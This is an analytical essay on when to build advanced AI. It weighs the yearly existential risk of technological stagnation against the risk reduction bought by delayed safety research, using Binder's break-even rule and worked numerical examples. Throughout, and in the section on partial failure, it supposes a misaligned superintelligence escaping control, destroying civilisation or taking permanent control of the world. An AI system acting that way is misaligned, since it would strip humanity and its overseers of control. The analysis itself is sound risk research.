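# Comparing the annual cost of stagnation with the risk reduction bought by delaying AI

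## State risks, transition risks and the question of when to build advanced AI

When to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is a question in the study of existential risks, which are catastrophes from which humanity would never recover. In the simplest version, a developer can switch on a superintelligent system, one far more capable than people at practically every intellectual task, either this year or next. The system has some chance of escaping control and destroying civilisation. A year of safety research would lower that chance, but during that year civilisation would face nuclear war, engineered pandemics and all other threats without the system's help. A developer who cared only about humanity's survival should wait if the year of research removes more risk than the year of exposure adds.

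Governments and companies now face practical versions of this choice. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), describes some current proposals. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would cap the existential risk that each leading company may incur per month. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has argued that slower gains in capability could allow a year or two for safety work. Gan points out that extra time helps only if safety research uses it to reduce risk, and that nobody has measured how well it does so.

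In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues that a world without superintelligence keeps its present dangers, and he expects them to grow as other powerful technologies appear. He therefore rejects the claim, sometimes made by people who want a halt, that not building AI is the safe option. He compares humanity to a patient with advanced heart disease who is considering a bypass. The risk of a fatal attack is small on any given day but accumulates, while surgery carries a much larger risk all at once. The patient may do better to wait for a more skilful surgeon. The comparison captures the structure of the problem well, but the choice of patient partly settles the answer in advance, because this patient will die within months if untreated. Bostrom counts only the interests of people now alive in this paper, and all of them will eventually die. Humanity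 as a species has no such prognosis, and people dispute how quickly the dangers it faces without superintelligence would destroy it.

### Two kinds of risk

Bostrom named the risks on the two sides of this choice "state risks" and "step risks" in chapter 14 of his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A state risk comes from a condition the world is in, and it accumulates for as long as the world stays there. Asteroids are the usual example. The Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry *State vs. step risk* explains that, unless someone deflects it, an asteroid of a given size is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029. Nuclear war is a man-made example, since the danger lasts as long as the arsenals do. A step risk comes from moving out of one condition into another, and the world faces it once. The standard case is the creation of the first superintelligent system. Toby Ord, an Oxford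 philosopher, uses the clearer term "transition risk" in chapter 7 of *The Precipice* (2020).

Stephen McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, treats AI as a transition risk, reasoning that total risk would jump when the first superintelligent system appeared and then stop rising. Either the catastrophe would have happened, or an aligned system (one that pursues the goals its makers intended) would be powerful enough to prevent all other catastrophes. He makes this true partly by definition. Bostrom concedes that AI may arrive through a series of incremental advances and deployments rather than a single launch, but he thinks the reasoning still applies.

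In Gan's model, "state hazard" is the danger of having an AI of a given capability in the world, where it can act against its developers' intentions for as long as it runs, and "step hazard" is the danger of training a stronger one. During a pause, the step hazard stops but the state hazard continues. Gan's state hazard comes from AI already deployed, whereas the state risks in the argument about stagnation come mainly from nuclear weapons, pathogens and natural disasters.

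Leaving a state risk sooner means less exposure to it, so there is always a reason to hurry. The total risk of a transition does not generally depend on how long the transition takes, so *State vs. step risk* finds no presumption for or against postponing it. The case for care also depends on preparation making the transition safer, which for AI means that safety research has to work.

Interviewing Ord about *The Precipice*, Andy Fitch summarized the book's advice as being that state risks need "to be met as fast as possible" and transition risks "to be managed as sustainably as possible". Ord replied by describing humanity on a narrow ledge, with a cliff rising on one side and a drop on the other. He said this is a dangerous stretch to get across, not an edge from which one can step back. Someone on such a ledge has reason both to reach the far end soon and to watch every step. Ord emphasizes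 caution, and wants a more mature humanity to devote as much time and talent to governing new technologies as it now devotes to developing them.

The advice to leave a dangerous state quickly and the advice to take a dangerous transition slowly both apply to building advanced AI. *Superintelligence* (2020), a reader's online summary of Bostrom's chapter, quotes his argument that superintelligence could all but eliminate asteroids, supervolcanoes and natural pandemics as existential threats. It would also reduce the risk of accidents with new technologies, since it would make fewer mistakes than people. Hurrying to escape the present dangers therefore means hurrying into the transition, and whether to do so depends only on the relative sizes of the risks.

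In 2014, Bostrom judged that the state risks of the world before AI were low compared with the transition risk of AI itself. *State vs. step risk* reaches a similar view from the rule that natural risks tend to be state risks and man-made risks tend to be transition risks, combined with Ord's estimate that most existential risk is man-made. The rule is loose, because McAleese classes nuclear war and climate change as state risks even though both are man-made.

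*Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on the chapter, reports a more unusual objection from Kenzi Amodei. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars, and nobody has seen a civilisation spreading among them, so some step between a bare star and a spacefaring civilisation must be extremely hard. If that step lies in humanity's future, it is probably something other than a runaway AI, because an AI that colonised space would be as visible as a civilisation that did. On this reasoning, the dangers before AI may be worse than the known threats suggest. But the hard step may well lie in the past, such as at the origin of life, and a commenter on the notes observed that an AI could destroy a civilisation without leaving the planet. The argument gives some reason to doubt low estimates of state risk, but it does not yield a figure.

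### What stagnation would cost

In this debate, stagnation means a long period with almost no technological progress or economic growth. People who warn against it usually have several kinds of harm in mind.

One risk of stagnation is that a catastrophe occurs while it lasts. A stagnant world would keep its nuclear arsenals and remain exposed to pandemics without developing better defences, so state risk would accumulate with each decade.

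Stagnation might also become permanent. Whether this counts as an existential catastrophe depends on the definition. Ord counts any outcome that destroys humanity's long-term potential, including a civilisation permanently reduced to foraging and a world permanently under totalitarian rule. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) uses a narrower definition, counting only catastrophes that kill everyone or permanently reduce global welfare to about zero. A world permanently stuck at today's standard of living would fail to realise most of what Ord hopes for, but it would not meet this narrower definition.

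Delay also means lost welfare, including undiscovered cures and forgone income. Bostrom notes that 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, many of whom a successful superintelligence might have saved. Weighing this enormous loss against a probability of extinction requires deciding how many lives or years of growth are worth a given chance of losing the whole future. A decade of lost growth matters little next to a small change in the odds of survival on an impersonal view, which counts all the people who might ever exist, but it can matter a great deal on a person-affecting view, which counts only people who already exist.

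Delaying AI is also easy to confuse with stagnation. If a government held back AI for five years while biotechnology and materials science kept advancing, the world would lack superintelligence, but it would not be stagnant and would face new dangers. McAleese thinks these dangers provide the strongest case for speed, because synthetic biology and nanotechnology may each bring a transition risk, and humanity would be more likely to survive those transitions if it already had an aligned superintelligence. This argument assumes continued progress, so someone who fears near-zero progress cannot also count the full danger of inventions that near-zero progress would prevent.

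### The informal argument for haste

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal, made the best-known recent version of the argument in an interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat, published on 26 June 2025. According to *The Billionaires Are Abandoning Humanity* (Heer, 2025), Thiel holds that Western civilisation entered a long stagnation in the 1970s, with slower growth, fewer world-changing discoveries and a general cultural malaise, and that it will stay there without a radical shake-up. *Peter Thiel Recognizes the Antichrist* (Cannon, 2025) reports that he makes an exception for digital technologies such as AI, and blames stagnation elsewhere on an anxiety about growth that produced risk aversion and regulation. The critic Alexander Stern, writing in *Commonweal* in September 2025, says Thiel worries that people who block AI and other breakthroughs in the name of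 safety may take away the final chance to escape stagnation.

The argument is that excessive caution is itself a danger, because progress has nearly stopped outside computing and AI could restart it. The claim of stagnation has support well beyond Thiel's circle. Heer, who is scornful of Thiel, says the idea is not absurd and cites the historians Eric Hobsbawm and Robert Brenner, both on the left, who analysed a long downturn beginning in the early 1970s. But Heer rejects Thiel's explanation, which blames the counterculture of the 1960s.

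If regulation and risk aversion hold back medicine and energy, they may also hold back an AI's discoveries in those fields. AI would then do less to end stagnation than the timing argument assumes.

A larger problem is that the stagnation Thiel describes is far from a threat to survival. Growth has slowed since the 1970s but remains well above zero. He regrets the absence of projects that, in Stern's account, range from a cure for dementia to a colony on Mars, but their absence is mostly a loss of welfare. To justify accepting a given risk from AI on these grounds, one would have to estimate the chance that civilisation ends in each year of continued stagnation and compare it with how much a year's delay would reduce the risk from AI.

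### Hazard rates and units

Estimates of background risks and AI risk rarely take the same form. Writers on background risks tend to give a probability per decade or century, while writers on AI give a single probability for the whole transition or a percentage by which that probability might fall.

The hazard rate is used to convert risks between periods. It is the probability per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Hazards add up over time, and Gan gives the formula for turning the total, H, into a probability: 1 − e^(−H). A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which is a probability of about 11%. Simple division is accurate enough for small risks, so 1% per decade is about 0.1% per year, but it gives too low a hazard for large ones. The AI Futures Project's worked example has a 75% chance of catastrophe over a full-speed development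 period of 18 months. Dividing by 18 gives 4.2% a month, but the cumulative hazard is 1.386, an average of 7.7% a month.

| Risk as quoted | Probability over one year, at a constant hazard |
|---|---|
| 1% per decade | about 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 per century (Ord's estimate for nuclear war, as McAleese reports it) | about 0.001% |
| 1% per month (the AI Futures Project's example of a cap) | about 11% |
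| 75% over 18 months (the AI Futures Project's worked example) | about 60% |

A 1% cap on AI risk and a 1% background risk can differ by a factor of about 120 in risk per month, if the cap is monthly and the background figure covers a decade.

Proportional and absolute reductions in risk are also easily confused. If the risk from AI is 30% and a year of safety work cuts it by a tenth, the new risk is 27%. That is a proportional fall of 10% but an absolute fall of 3 percentage points, and humanity's chance of survival rises by 3 points. In his paper, McAleese estimates that each year of alignment research would reduce AI risk by about 1%, starting from 50%, and that the problem would take about 50 years to solve. He must mean one percentage point a year, because a proportional fall of 1% a year would leave the risk at about 30% after 50 years.

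The stagnation hazard, λ, is the yearly probability of permanent catastrophe from risks that last as long as stagnation does and that successful AI would remove. It excludes recessions, because civilisation recovers from them, and any danger that would persist after AI had gone well. AI failure risk, q, is the probability that the transition to advanced AI ends in permanent catastrophe if it happens at a given date. Humanity runs this risk once, so q is not a hazard rate, and λ should be compared with the amount by which q falls in a year. The rate of safety progress, k, measures that fall in proportional terms. If q falls continuously by a total of 10% over a year, k is about 0.105.

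As an illustration, if q is 30%, progress lowers it by 10% a year and the stagnation hazard is 1% per decade, then waiting one year removes 3 points of AI risk and adds about 0.1 points of exposure to other risks. The added exposure counts for somewhat less than that, because ending stagnation is valuable only if the AI does not fail. The ratio is therefore at least thirty to one, rather than the ten to one suggested by comparing 10% with 1% directly. The result also depends on the starting value of q. If q is 3%, the same 10% of progress removes only 0.3 points of AI risk, which is much closer to the exposure added by waiting.

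## The break-even rule, and why ending stagnation counts only if AI goes well

Damon Binder built a small mathematical model of this comparison in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, a July 2021 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do practically any intellectual task a person can. Binder asks what is best for humanity's survival, a question Bostrom left for future work, which he says might never get done.

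Binder assumes that humanity faces some risk of extinction every year until it builds a superintelligent system, and that it can build one whenever it likes. If the system is aligned, the background risk ends and humanity achieves its full potential; otherwise, humanity goes extinct. The only aim is to maximise the chance of the good outcome, so income, illness and ordinary deaths during the wait do not count.

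Real attempts to build such a system might fail and leave the world as it was. Binder notes that if these failures do little harm, they do not affect whether trying now is better than waiting. His more important simplifications are ignoring futures worse than extinction and assuming that an aligned system removes all of the background risk. He thinks his reasoning also applies outside AI, for example to a geoengineering project that would permanently lower the risk from climate change but could cause a catastrophe if botched.

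### Deriving the rule

In the argument about stagnation, the stagnation hazard λ takes the place of Binder's background risk. Humanity gets a good outcome from AI built at time t only if it survives until t and the transition then succeeds. With a constant hazard, the chance of surviving for t years is e^(−λt). The chance that the transition succeeds is 1 − q(t). If the two risks are independent, the chance of a good outcome, W, is the product:

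W(t) = e^(−λt) × (1 − q(t))

Waiting lowers the first factor and, if safety research works, raises the second. Differentiating with respect to t shows which effect is larger at any moment:

W′(t) = e^(−λt) × [−q′(t) − λ(1 − q(t))]

Here q′(t) is the rate at which AI failure risk changes. It is negative while safety improves, so −q′(t) is the yearly fall in risk. The term in front of the brackets is always positive, which means that W rises with further delay whenever the expression inside the brackets is positive. Waiting therefore pays as long as

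−q′(t) > λ(1 − q(t))

The left side of this break-even rule is the number of percentage points of AI risk that a year of waiting removes. The right side is the number of percentage points lost to stagnation in that year, after allowing for the chance that AI would have failed anyway.

Bostrom summarizes Binder's result by saying that the optimum comes when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. "Safety" here has to mean the chance of success, 1 − q. Dividing both sides of the rule by 1 − q shows that the proportional yearly growth in the chance of success equals λ, which is the condition Bostrom describes. Someone who took the rate of safety improvement to mean k, the proportional fall in AI failure risk, would compare 10% a year with 0.1% a year and conclude that humanity should wait forever.

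The rule compares one moment with the next, so it can mislead when safety progress is uneven. Suppose AI failure risk, q, is 30% and research has stalled, but everyone expects it to resume in five years. Because q doesn't fall during the stall, a developer who looked only at the coming year would build immediately. But with a stagnation hazard of 0.1% a year, waiting out the stall lowers the chance of a good outcome by less than half a percentage point, and later safety progress could raise it by far more. Binder mentions this limitation in a footnote. The developer should build only if no later date offers a better chance, and the yearly comparison is enough to determine this when safety progress slows smoothly.

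Binder also shows that if the background hazard never falls below some positive level, humanity should eventually build the system, however dangerous it is. A constant hazard makes extinction certain in the long run, and any chance of success is better than that. The same reasoning limits how long waiting can be worthwhile. Building today succeeds with probability 1 − q(0), while building after t years succeeds with probability at most e^(−λt), even if research removes all the AI risk. No delay longer than (1/λ) × ln(1/(1 − q(0))) can therefore be worthwhile. This limit is about 357 years for an initial AI risk of 30% and a hazard of 0.1% a year.

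### The optimal delay

To get an actual date, one needs an assumption about how q falls over time. Binder assumes exponential decline, which means that each year removes the same proportion of whatever risk remains. If q starts at q0 and falls at rate k, then q(t) = q0 × e^(−kt), and the yearly fall at any time is kq. The break-even condition becomes kq = λ(1 − q), and solving for q gives the level of AI risk at which humanity should stop waiting:

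q* = λ/(λ + k)

The starting risk does not appear in this threshold. Two civilisations with the same λ and k should build at the same level of AI risk, and the one that starts out in more danger simply takes longer to get there. The optimal delay is the time q needs to fall from q0 to the threshold:

t* = (1/k) × ln(q0(λ + k)/λ)

If the result is negative, q0 is already below the threshold and the optimal delay is zero.

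Bostrom derives nearly the same formula by maximising the expected remaining years of life of people now alive, with one mortality rate before superintelligence and a lower one after it. If the later rate is zero, his solution has exactly the form of the equation above, with an ordinary person's yearly risk of dying in place of λ. That risk is far higher than most estimates of the risk to civilisation, so the same formula can support much shorter delays for individuals.

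### A worked example

This example again assumes a stagnation hazard of 0.1% a year, an AI failure risk of 30% today and safety progress of 10% a year, which makes k about 0.105. The values are only illustrative, though Binder's own example uses the same hazard and rate of progress.

The first year of waiting gains 3 percentage points and loses about 0.07 points, after adjusting for the chance that AI fails. The gain is about forty times the loss, and waiting remains better for a long time, as the table shows.

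| Delay in years | AI failure risk if built then | Points gained by one more year | Points lost by one more year | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 3.0 | 0.07 | 70.0% |
| 10 | 10.5% | 1.05 | 0.09 | 88.6% |
| 20 | 3.6% | 0.36 | 0.10 | 94.4% |
| 33 | 0.9% | 0.09 | 0.10 | 95.9% |
| 50 | 0.2% | 0.02 | 0.10 | 95.0% |
| 100 | under 0.001% | close to 0 | 0.10 | 90.5% |

The gain from another year of delay shrinks along with the remaining AI risk, while the loss rises towards 0.1 percentage points. The two are equal after about 33 years, when AI failure risk has fallen to 0.94%. By then, the background hazard has removed about 3.2% of the original chance of survival, so most of humanity's risk under the best possible plan comes from waiting, not from AI.

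The exact date matters much less than the early years of delay. The first ten years raise the chance of a good outcome by almost 19 points, out of the 26 points available from waiting the full 33 years. Building 13 years too early gives up 1.4 points, and building 17 years too late gives up 0.9. A planner unsure about λ or k could therefore miss the best date by more than a decade and lose fairly little, but would lose most of the benefit by skipping the first decade of delay.

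Building AI immediately would be justified if stagnation were dangerous enough. The initial yearly gain from delay equals the initial yearly loss when the stagnation hazard is λ = kq0/(1 − q0), or about 4.5% a year. At that rate, the chance of permanent catastrophe is about 36% per decade. If the hazard stayed at 0.1% a year, building immediately would be right if safety research were nearly useless, cutting AI failure risk by less than about 0.23% a year in proportional terms, or 0.07 percentage points.

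### How the delay depends on the inputs

Doubling the starting risk from 30% to 60% adds less than seven years to the optimal delay in this example, because a risk that falls by 10% a year halves in roughly seven years. Raising the stagnation hazard tenfold, from 0.1% to 1% a year, shortens the optimal delay from 33 years to about 12.

As safety progress slows, the optimal delay first lengthens and then falls to zero. If research cuts AI failure risk by 50% a year, the optimal delay is about 8 years, because the work is soon done. At 10% a year it is 33 years, and at 1% a year it is about 119 years. At 0.2% a year it is zero, because research is too slow to justify the exposure. Bostrom's models show the same pattern: very fast and very slow progress both favour an early launch, while intermediate rates favour the longest waits. A pessimist about alignment research may therefore want a much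 longer delay than an optimist, or no delay at all, depending on how pessimistic they are.

All of this assumes that each year removes a constant proportion of the remaining risk. McAleese considers diminishing returns, growth in the number of researchers and the possibility that research becomes more relevant as AGI approaches, and guesses that together they make progress roughly linear. He estimates that each year of delay removes one percentage point of risk. Since 1 − q cannot exceed 1, waiting then reduces total risk throughout the full 50 years at any stagnation hazard below 1% a year. Once the problem is solved, further delay adds stagnation risk without reducing AI risk.

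At the end of his paper, McAleese does allow for diminishing returns. He expects the yearly benefit of alignment research to fall at some point below the yearly risk that somebody creates another dangerous technology, such as self-replicating nanotechnology. This is the break-even rule, applied to a wider set of background risks than stagnation alone would produce. He also thinks humanity could delay superintelligence by a thousand years without accumulating much state risk, since his figure of 0.003% a year would add up to about 3%. That may be a small risk, but under the rule there would be no reason to accept most of it, because the research would have finished 950 years earlier.

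### Why the success factor belongs in the rule

AI ends the risk from stagnation only if the transition to AI succeeds. If the transition fails, having avoided a year of stagnation is worth nothing. The break-even rule therefore multiplies the annual stagnation risk by 1 − q, the probability that the transition succeeds. This factor is easy to leave out. Someone arguing for haste might reason that stagnation carries a 0.1% risk each year and AI would end stagnation, so each year of delay adds 0.1 percentage points of risk, but this assumes that the transition is certain to succeed.

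If 1,000 civilisations in the position of the worked example all build AI today, 700 succeed and 300 fail. If they all wait a year, one perishes from some other cause. Because that civilisation had only a 70% chance of success to begin with, its loss removes 0.7 of an expected success. The other 999 then build with a 73% chance, and about 729 succeed. The delay therefore produces about 29 more successes, even after the loss of one civilisation.

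Treating escape from stagnation as certain overstates the cost of delay by a factor of 1/(1 − q).

| AI failure risk | Stated cost of a year, if escape were certain | Actual cost of a year | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 points | 0.09 points | one ninth |
| 30% | 0.10 points | 0.07 points | about 43% |
| 50% | 0.10 points | 0.05 points | twofold |
| 90% | 0.10 points | 0.01 points | tenfold |

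Mistakenly leaving out the factor 1 − q hardly changes the best date in the worked example. After 33 years q is below 1%, so the factor is close to 1. The mistake matters more when deciding whether to build immediately, because q is highest then. Without the factor, a stagnation hazard of 3.2% a year would seem enough to justify building at once, but the correct threshold is 4.5%.

McAleese leaves the factor out when he compares a yearly fall of about 1% in AI risk with a yearly increase of 0.003% in state risk and calls this a 300-fold difference. Given his starting AI risk of 50%, the increase in state risk should count half as much, which doubles the ratio. Correcting the omission therefore strengthens his conclusion that waiting is better as far as state risks are concerned.

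Careful people may get this wrong because gains and losses add together in most everyday decisions. A business that loses money in one market can make it up in another. But humanity has to survive every existential risk, so the chances of surviving each one multiply. Suppose the chances of surviving two catastrophes are 4% and 40%. Raising the 4% to 9% does more good than raising the 40% to 80%, because 9% of 40% is larger than 4% of 80%. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) derives the best way to divide resources among several risks when the aim is to survive them all, and compares it with what people chose. The 2,072 participants responded sensibly to how far money could reduce each risk, but spent too little on the risks that humanity was least likely to survive.

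The participants divided budgets rather than choosing dates for building AI, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about this debate. But the same arithmetic applies. If AI failure risk is 90% and the background risk is small, removing a percentage point of AI risk is worth about ten times as much as removing a percentage point of background risk. A person who adds the two risks together will undervalue safety work most when AI is most dangerous.

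### If AI removes only part of the hazard

Even a successful transition might leave some dangers in place. An aligned system could be good at detecting asteroids and designing vaccines but unable to make rival governments give up their weapons. Let f be the fraction of the background hazard λ that success removes. Humanity faces the remaining (1 − f)λ every year, both before and after it builds AI, so the chance of surviving that hazard until some distant date doesn't depend on when AI is built. The remaining hazard therefore doesn't affect the comparison, and the yearly cost of delay becomes fλ(1 − q).

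In the worked example, if AI would remove only half of the 0.1% hazard, the first year of waiting adds 0.035 points of risk instead of 0.07. The optimal delay grows from 33 years to about 39, and only a total background hazard of about 9% a year or more would justify building at once. The λ in the break-even rule already includes this adjustment because it covers only the hazard that successful AI would remove. Published estimates usually cover all existential risk from a given source, so anyone who uses them needs to multiply them by f first.

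A lasting hazard also lowers the value of the future that a successful transition secures. According to Riley Harris's *Summary* of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, efforts to prevent an existential catastrophe are worth more in a safer world than in a dangerous one. If humanity is likely to perish from something else soon after the AI transition, surviving the transition gives it a shorter future. This reduces the value of safety work and the value of ending stagnation by the same proportion, so it does not affect which of the two a planner should prefer. It matters once the planner also weighs lost income or the deaths of people now alive, because a shorter future reduces how far the survival of civilisation outweighs these other concerns.

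### If failure is only partial

Binder assumes that an unaligned system would end humanity. Bostrom considers it far from certain that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, so he concludes that we can tolerate a higher probability of misalignment than of extinction. To include failures that humanity survives, let v be the share of the future's full value that remains after a failed transition. The expected value of building at time t is then e^(−λt) × (1 − q + qv). Differentiating as before gives a yearly cost of delay of λ(1 − q + qv) and reduces the benefit of safety progress from −q′ to −q′(1 − v).

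Both changes favour building AI sooner. If a failed transition keeps half of the value, the first year of delay in the worked example gains 1.5 points instead of 3 and loses 0.085 instead of 0.07. The optimal delay falls to about 26 years, and the stagnation hazard that would justify building at once falls from 4.5% to about 1.9% a year.

The value of v depends on the moral view as well as on the AI's behaviour. A misaligned system might take permanent control of the world but leave the eight billion people on Earth alive and comfortable. On a person-affecting view this could be a mild failure, with v close to 1. On the impersonal view v could be close to zero, because nearly all the value lies in the long-term future, which humanity would no longer control. Bostrom's observation therefore supports his own argument, which counts only existing people, more than it supports an argument about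 humanity's long-term potential.

A negative v represents a failure worse than extinction, such as a future full of suffering. If v is −1, failure is as bad as success is good. The first year of delay then gains 6 points and loses only 0.04, and the optimal delay rises to about 39 years.

### If stagnation would end without AI

Stagnation might end through better institutions, a new energy source or an unforeseen invention. Suppose it has a constant chance μ per year of ending by itself, and that the hazard λ ends with it. The chance that stagnation continues after s years is then e^(−μs). Adding up λe^(−μs) over a delay of t years gives an expected cumulative hazard of (λ/μ) × (1 − e^(−μt)), which cannot exceed λ/μ.

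If stagnation would last 50 years on average, μ is 2% a year. With λ at 0.1% a year, the cumulative hazard then stays below 0.05 however long the delay. Without the chance of recovery, a 500-year delay would bring it to 0.5. In the worked example, allowing for recovery increases the optimal delay only from 33 years to about 41, because most of the gain comes in the early years, when stagnation would probably still be going on. The cap on cumulative hazard matters far more to the argument that a long pause on AI would expose humanity to centuries of danger.

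Thiel's fear that excessive caution would block the last way out of stagnation amounts to assuming that μ is practically zero. That assumption needs its own defence, because slow growth does not have to last for ever. The cap applies only to risks that would disappear when growth returned. Nuclear arsenals could easily outlast a stagnation, and renewed growth might create new dangers.

### If the two risks are linked

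Multiplying the two chances is correct only if the background hazard and the AI risk are independent. They may well have a common cause, since weak institutions make both nuclear war and the deployment of a dangerous AI more likely. Suppose humanity is equally likely to live in either of two worlds. In the well-governed one, the stagnation hazard is 0.02% a year and AI failure risk is 10%. In the badly governed one, they are 0.18% and 50%. The averages are the same as in the worked example, 0.1% and 30%, but the first year of waiting lowers the chance of a good outcome by 0.054 percentage points instead of 0.07. The loss is smaller because most of the background hazard falls on the badly governed world, where AI is less likely to go well.

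Weak institutions might also waste the time that a delay provides. If the badly governed world cuts its AI risk by only 5% a year while the other cuts its risk by 10%, the average gain from the first year falls from 3 percentage points to 1.75. The correlation then lowers both the cost and the benefit of waiting, and in this case it lowers the benefit by more. Waiting is still clearly better with these numbers, but a planner whose figures were close to break-even would have to account for the correlation.

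The risks could also be linked because one disaster makes another more likely. McAleese argues that a war between great powers would make it harder to coordinate on AI and would increase technological competition, even if the war fell far short of ending civilisation. Severe climate change could have similar effects through conflicts over water and other resources, and a poorer, more desperate population might be more willing to adopt risky technology. λ includes only permanent catastrophes, so it leaves out this damage.

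A rough correction adds the yearly chance of such a disaster multiplied by the amount it would raise AI failure risk. If a major war has a 1% chance of happening each year and would raise AI failure risk by 5 percentage points, each year of waiting adds another 0.05 points of risk. That is nearly as much as the 0.07 points from permanent catastrophe in the first year of the worked example. The optimal delay would fall from 33 years to about 29. The true effect might be smaller, because survivors could wait longer to offset some of the added risk. McAleese's own practical conclusion is more about cooperation than speed. He recommends keeping relations between states friendly, or carrying out the plans that need cooperation while peace lasts.

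### Actors who fear for their own survival

So far λ has been the hazard to humanity as a whole, but the actors who decide when to build AI don't represent humanity. Binder points out that most actors care more about their own survival, or that of their descendants and ideals, than about the survival of the species. A government can be destroyed in a war that humanity survives, so the hazard it cares about is higher than humanity's, and by the break-even rule it will accept more AI risk.

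Suppose a government in the worked example puts the chance of its own destruction at 1% a year, ten times humanity's hazard. Acting in its own interest, it would build AI after about 12 years, once the risk of failure had fallen to 8.7%. Humanity would do best to wait 33 years, until the risk was 0.94%. If the government builds after 12 years, humanity's chance of a good outcome falls from 95.9% to about 90.3%, even if the government is neither reckless nor mistaken about the facts.

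Binder concludes that publishing a new safety technique might increase existential risk if it made AI just safe enough for a selfish actor to deploy, but still more dangerous than humanity should accept. This does not follow from the simplest version of his model. If a technique cuts the risk of AI failure from 15% to 5%, the government in the example builds AI immediately. Without the technique, it would have built AI about five years later at a risk of 8.7%, which is worse for everyone. The technique can backfire only if something else would have restrained the government, such as a treaty that made it wait for the level of risk that suits humanity. Waiting under such a treaty for the risk to fall from 15% to 0.94% would have given humanity a 96.5% chance of a good outcome, compared with 95% from the earlier launch.

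Competition can push actors further than their own interests justify. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build AGI and identifies a critical market size. Firms expect to gain from achieving AGI when the market is smaller than this, but in a larger market they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but it can raise or lower the risk of catastrophe, depending on whether the market is above or below the critical size. The paper also finds that mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments and the entry of a cautious public developer can each help in some circumstances.

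## How much risk stagnation adds per decade

The worked example set the stagnation hazard at 0.1% a year, or about 1% per decade. The philosopher William MacAskill used the same figure, only as an illustration, when discussing his new book *What We Owe the Future* with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in August 2022. At that rate, a century of stagnation carries a 9.5% chance of permanent catastrophe, and five centuries carry a 39% chance. Better-supported estimates range from about one-eightieth of that rate to slightly over 1.5 times it.

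### Why a world without progress could stay dangerous

MacAskill imagines that in 50 years people can engineer deadly pathogens but have no adequate defence against them, and that progress then stops. Humanity would be stuck in what the astronomer Carl Sagan called the "time of perils". People would still know how to make the weapons, but they would never invent the defences that might have made them harmless. One possible defence is far-UVC, a narrow band of ultraviolet light that might sterilise the air in occupied rooms. MacAskill hopes that, if it works, builders could put it into ordinary light fittings and stop nearly all respiratory pandemics.

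Some defences need money and organisation more than invention. For example, MacAskill wants laboratories around the world to screen wastewater for unfamiliar viruses, and a stagnating world could still pay for that. If governments kept investing in safety, the risk per decade would fall even without new technology.

Other changes would raise it. In the notes to *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill gives about a 1% chance that a catastrophe this century throws humanity back to pre-industrial technology, and at least a 95% chance that humanity would then recover. If people had already burned the easily accessible fossil fuels, he would put the chance of recovery below 90%. A civilisation that stagnated while still running on coal and oil would slowly use up the fuel it would need to rebuild, so a later collapse would be more likely to be permanent.

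MacAskill's second worry is that values might worsen during hundreds of years of stagnation. Dictatorships might replace liberal democracies, and whichever values prevailed when growth resumed could shape everything afterwards. But values might also improve in that time, and he is agnostic about which is more likely. The economist Benjamin Friedman has argued that people cooperate more readily when the economy is growing, which MacAskill finds plausible. However, Friedman's evidence covers years and decades within democracies, so it offers little guidance about centuries, and neither his evidence nor MacAskill's argument provides a number to add to λ.

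### How growth could slow almost to nothing

One reason to expect stagnation is that new ideas take more and more work to find. Albert Einstein developed special relativity in his spare time while working as a patent clerk, whereas finding the Higgs boson took a collider costing billions of dollars. MacAskill cites the economics paper "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" as evidence that the pattern is general. Technology has kept advancing because the number of researchers has grown enormously. World population rose by about seven billion in two centuries, and a growing share of people went into research.

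Neither the population nor the share of people doing research can grow indefinitely. MacAskill said in 2022 that population would level off at around 11 billion and that fertility was below replacement on every continent except Africa. The share of people doing research cannot exceed 100%, and its practical limit is probably far lower.

Semi-endogenous growth theory, the branch of economics he relies on, expresses this in a short equation. If A is the level of technology and R is research effort, technology grows at the rate

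g = cR/A^β

where c is a constant and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Keeping g constant requires R to grow at β times g. With an illustrative β of 3, technological growth of 1% a year requires research effort to grow by 3% a year, doubling about every 23 years.

Once research effort stops growing, the equation gives g(t) = g0/(1 + βg0t). Growth of 1% a year falls to 0.5% after 33 years and 0.25% after a century. Technology still advances by 59% over that century, compared with 172% if growth had stayed at 1%. With a constant number of researchers, growth therefore slows over a long period, and defences keep improving during it.

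A shrinking population is worse. If research effort fell by 1% a year, technology in this example could never advance by more than 59%. That limit is much closer to the permanent halt that the argument about stagnation depends on.

As MacAskill understands them, the standard models allow roughly another century of progress before the slowdown takes full effect. Some economists see productivity figures as a sign that it has already begun. Total factor productivity, the part of output that growth in labour and capital does not explain, grew more slowly over the 50 years before the interview. MacAskill is also sympathetic to the view that most technologies outside computing and communications have changed only incrementally since 1970. But if near-zero progress is decades away, most of a ten-year or even thirty-year delay to AI would pass before stagnation arrived, and λ would not apply in full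 to those years.

### How likely MacAskill thinks all this is

In the notes to *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill gives a 35% chance that growth slows towards stagnation over the rest of this century, 30% that it becomes faster than today's, 25% that it continues at its usual 2–4% a year, and 10% that a catastrophe kills billions. He told 80,000 Hours that one in three was probably now "a little high" for stagnation, though not wildly so.

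He also estimates the chance that civilisation ends by 2100 at between 0.1% and 1%, excluding a takeover by misaligned AI, to which he gives another 3%. He thinks most of the remaining risk comes from engineered pathogens, automated weapons and unknown technologies. Spread over the 78 years from 2022, the 0.1% to 1% range is 0.0013% to 0.013% a year, eight to eighty times lower than his illustrative 0.1%.

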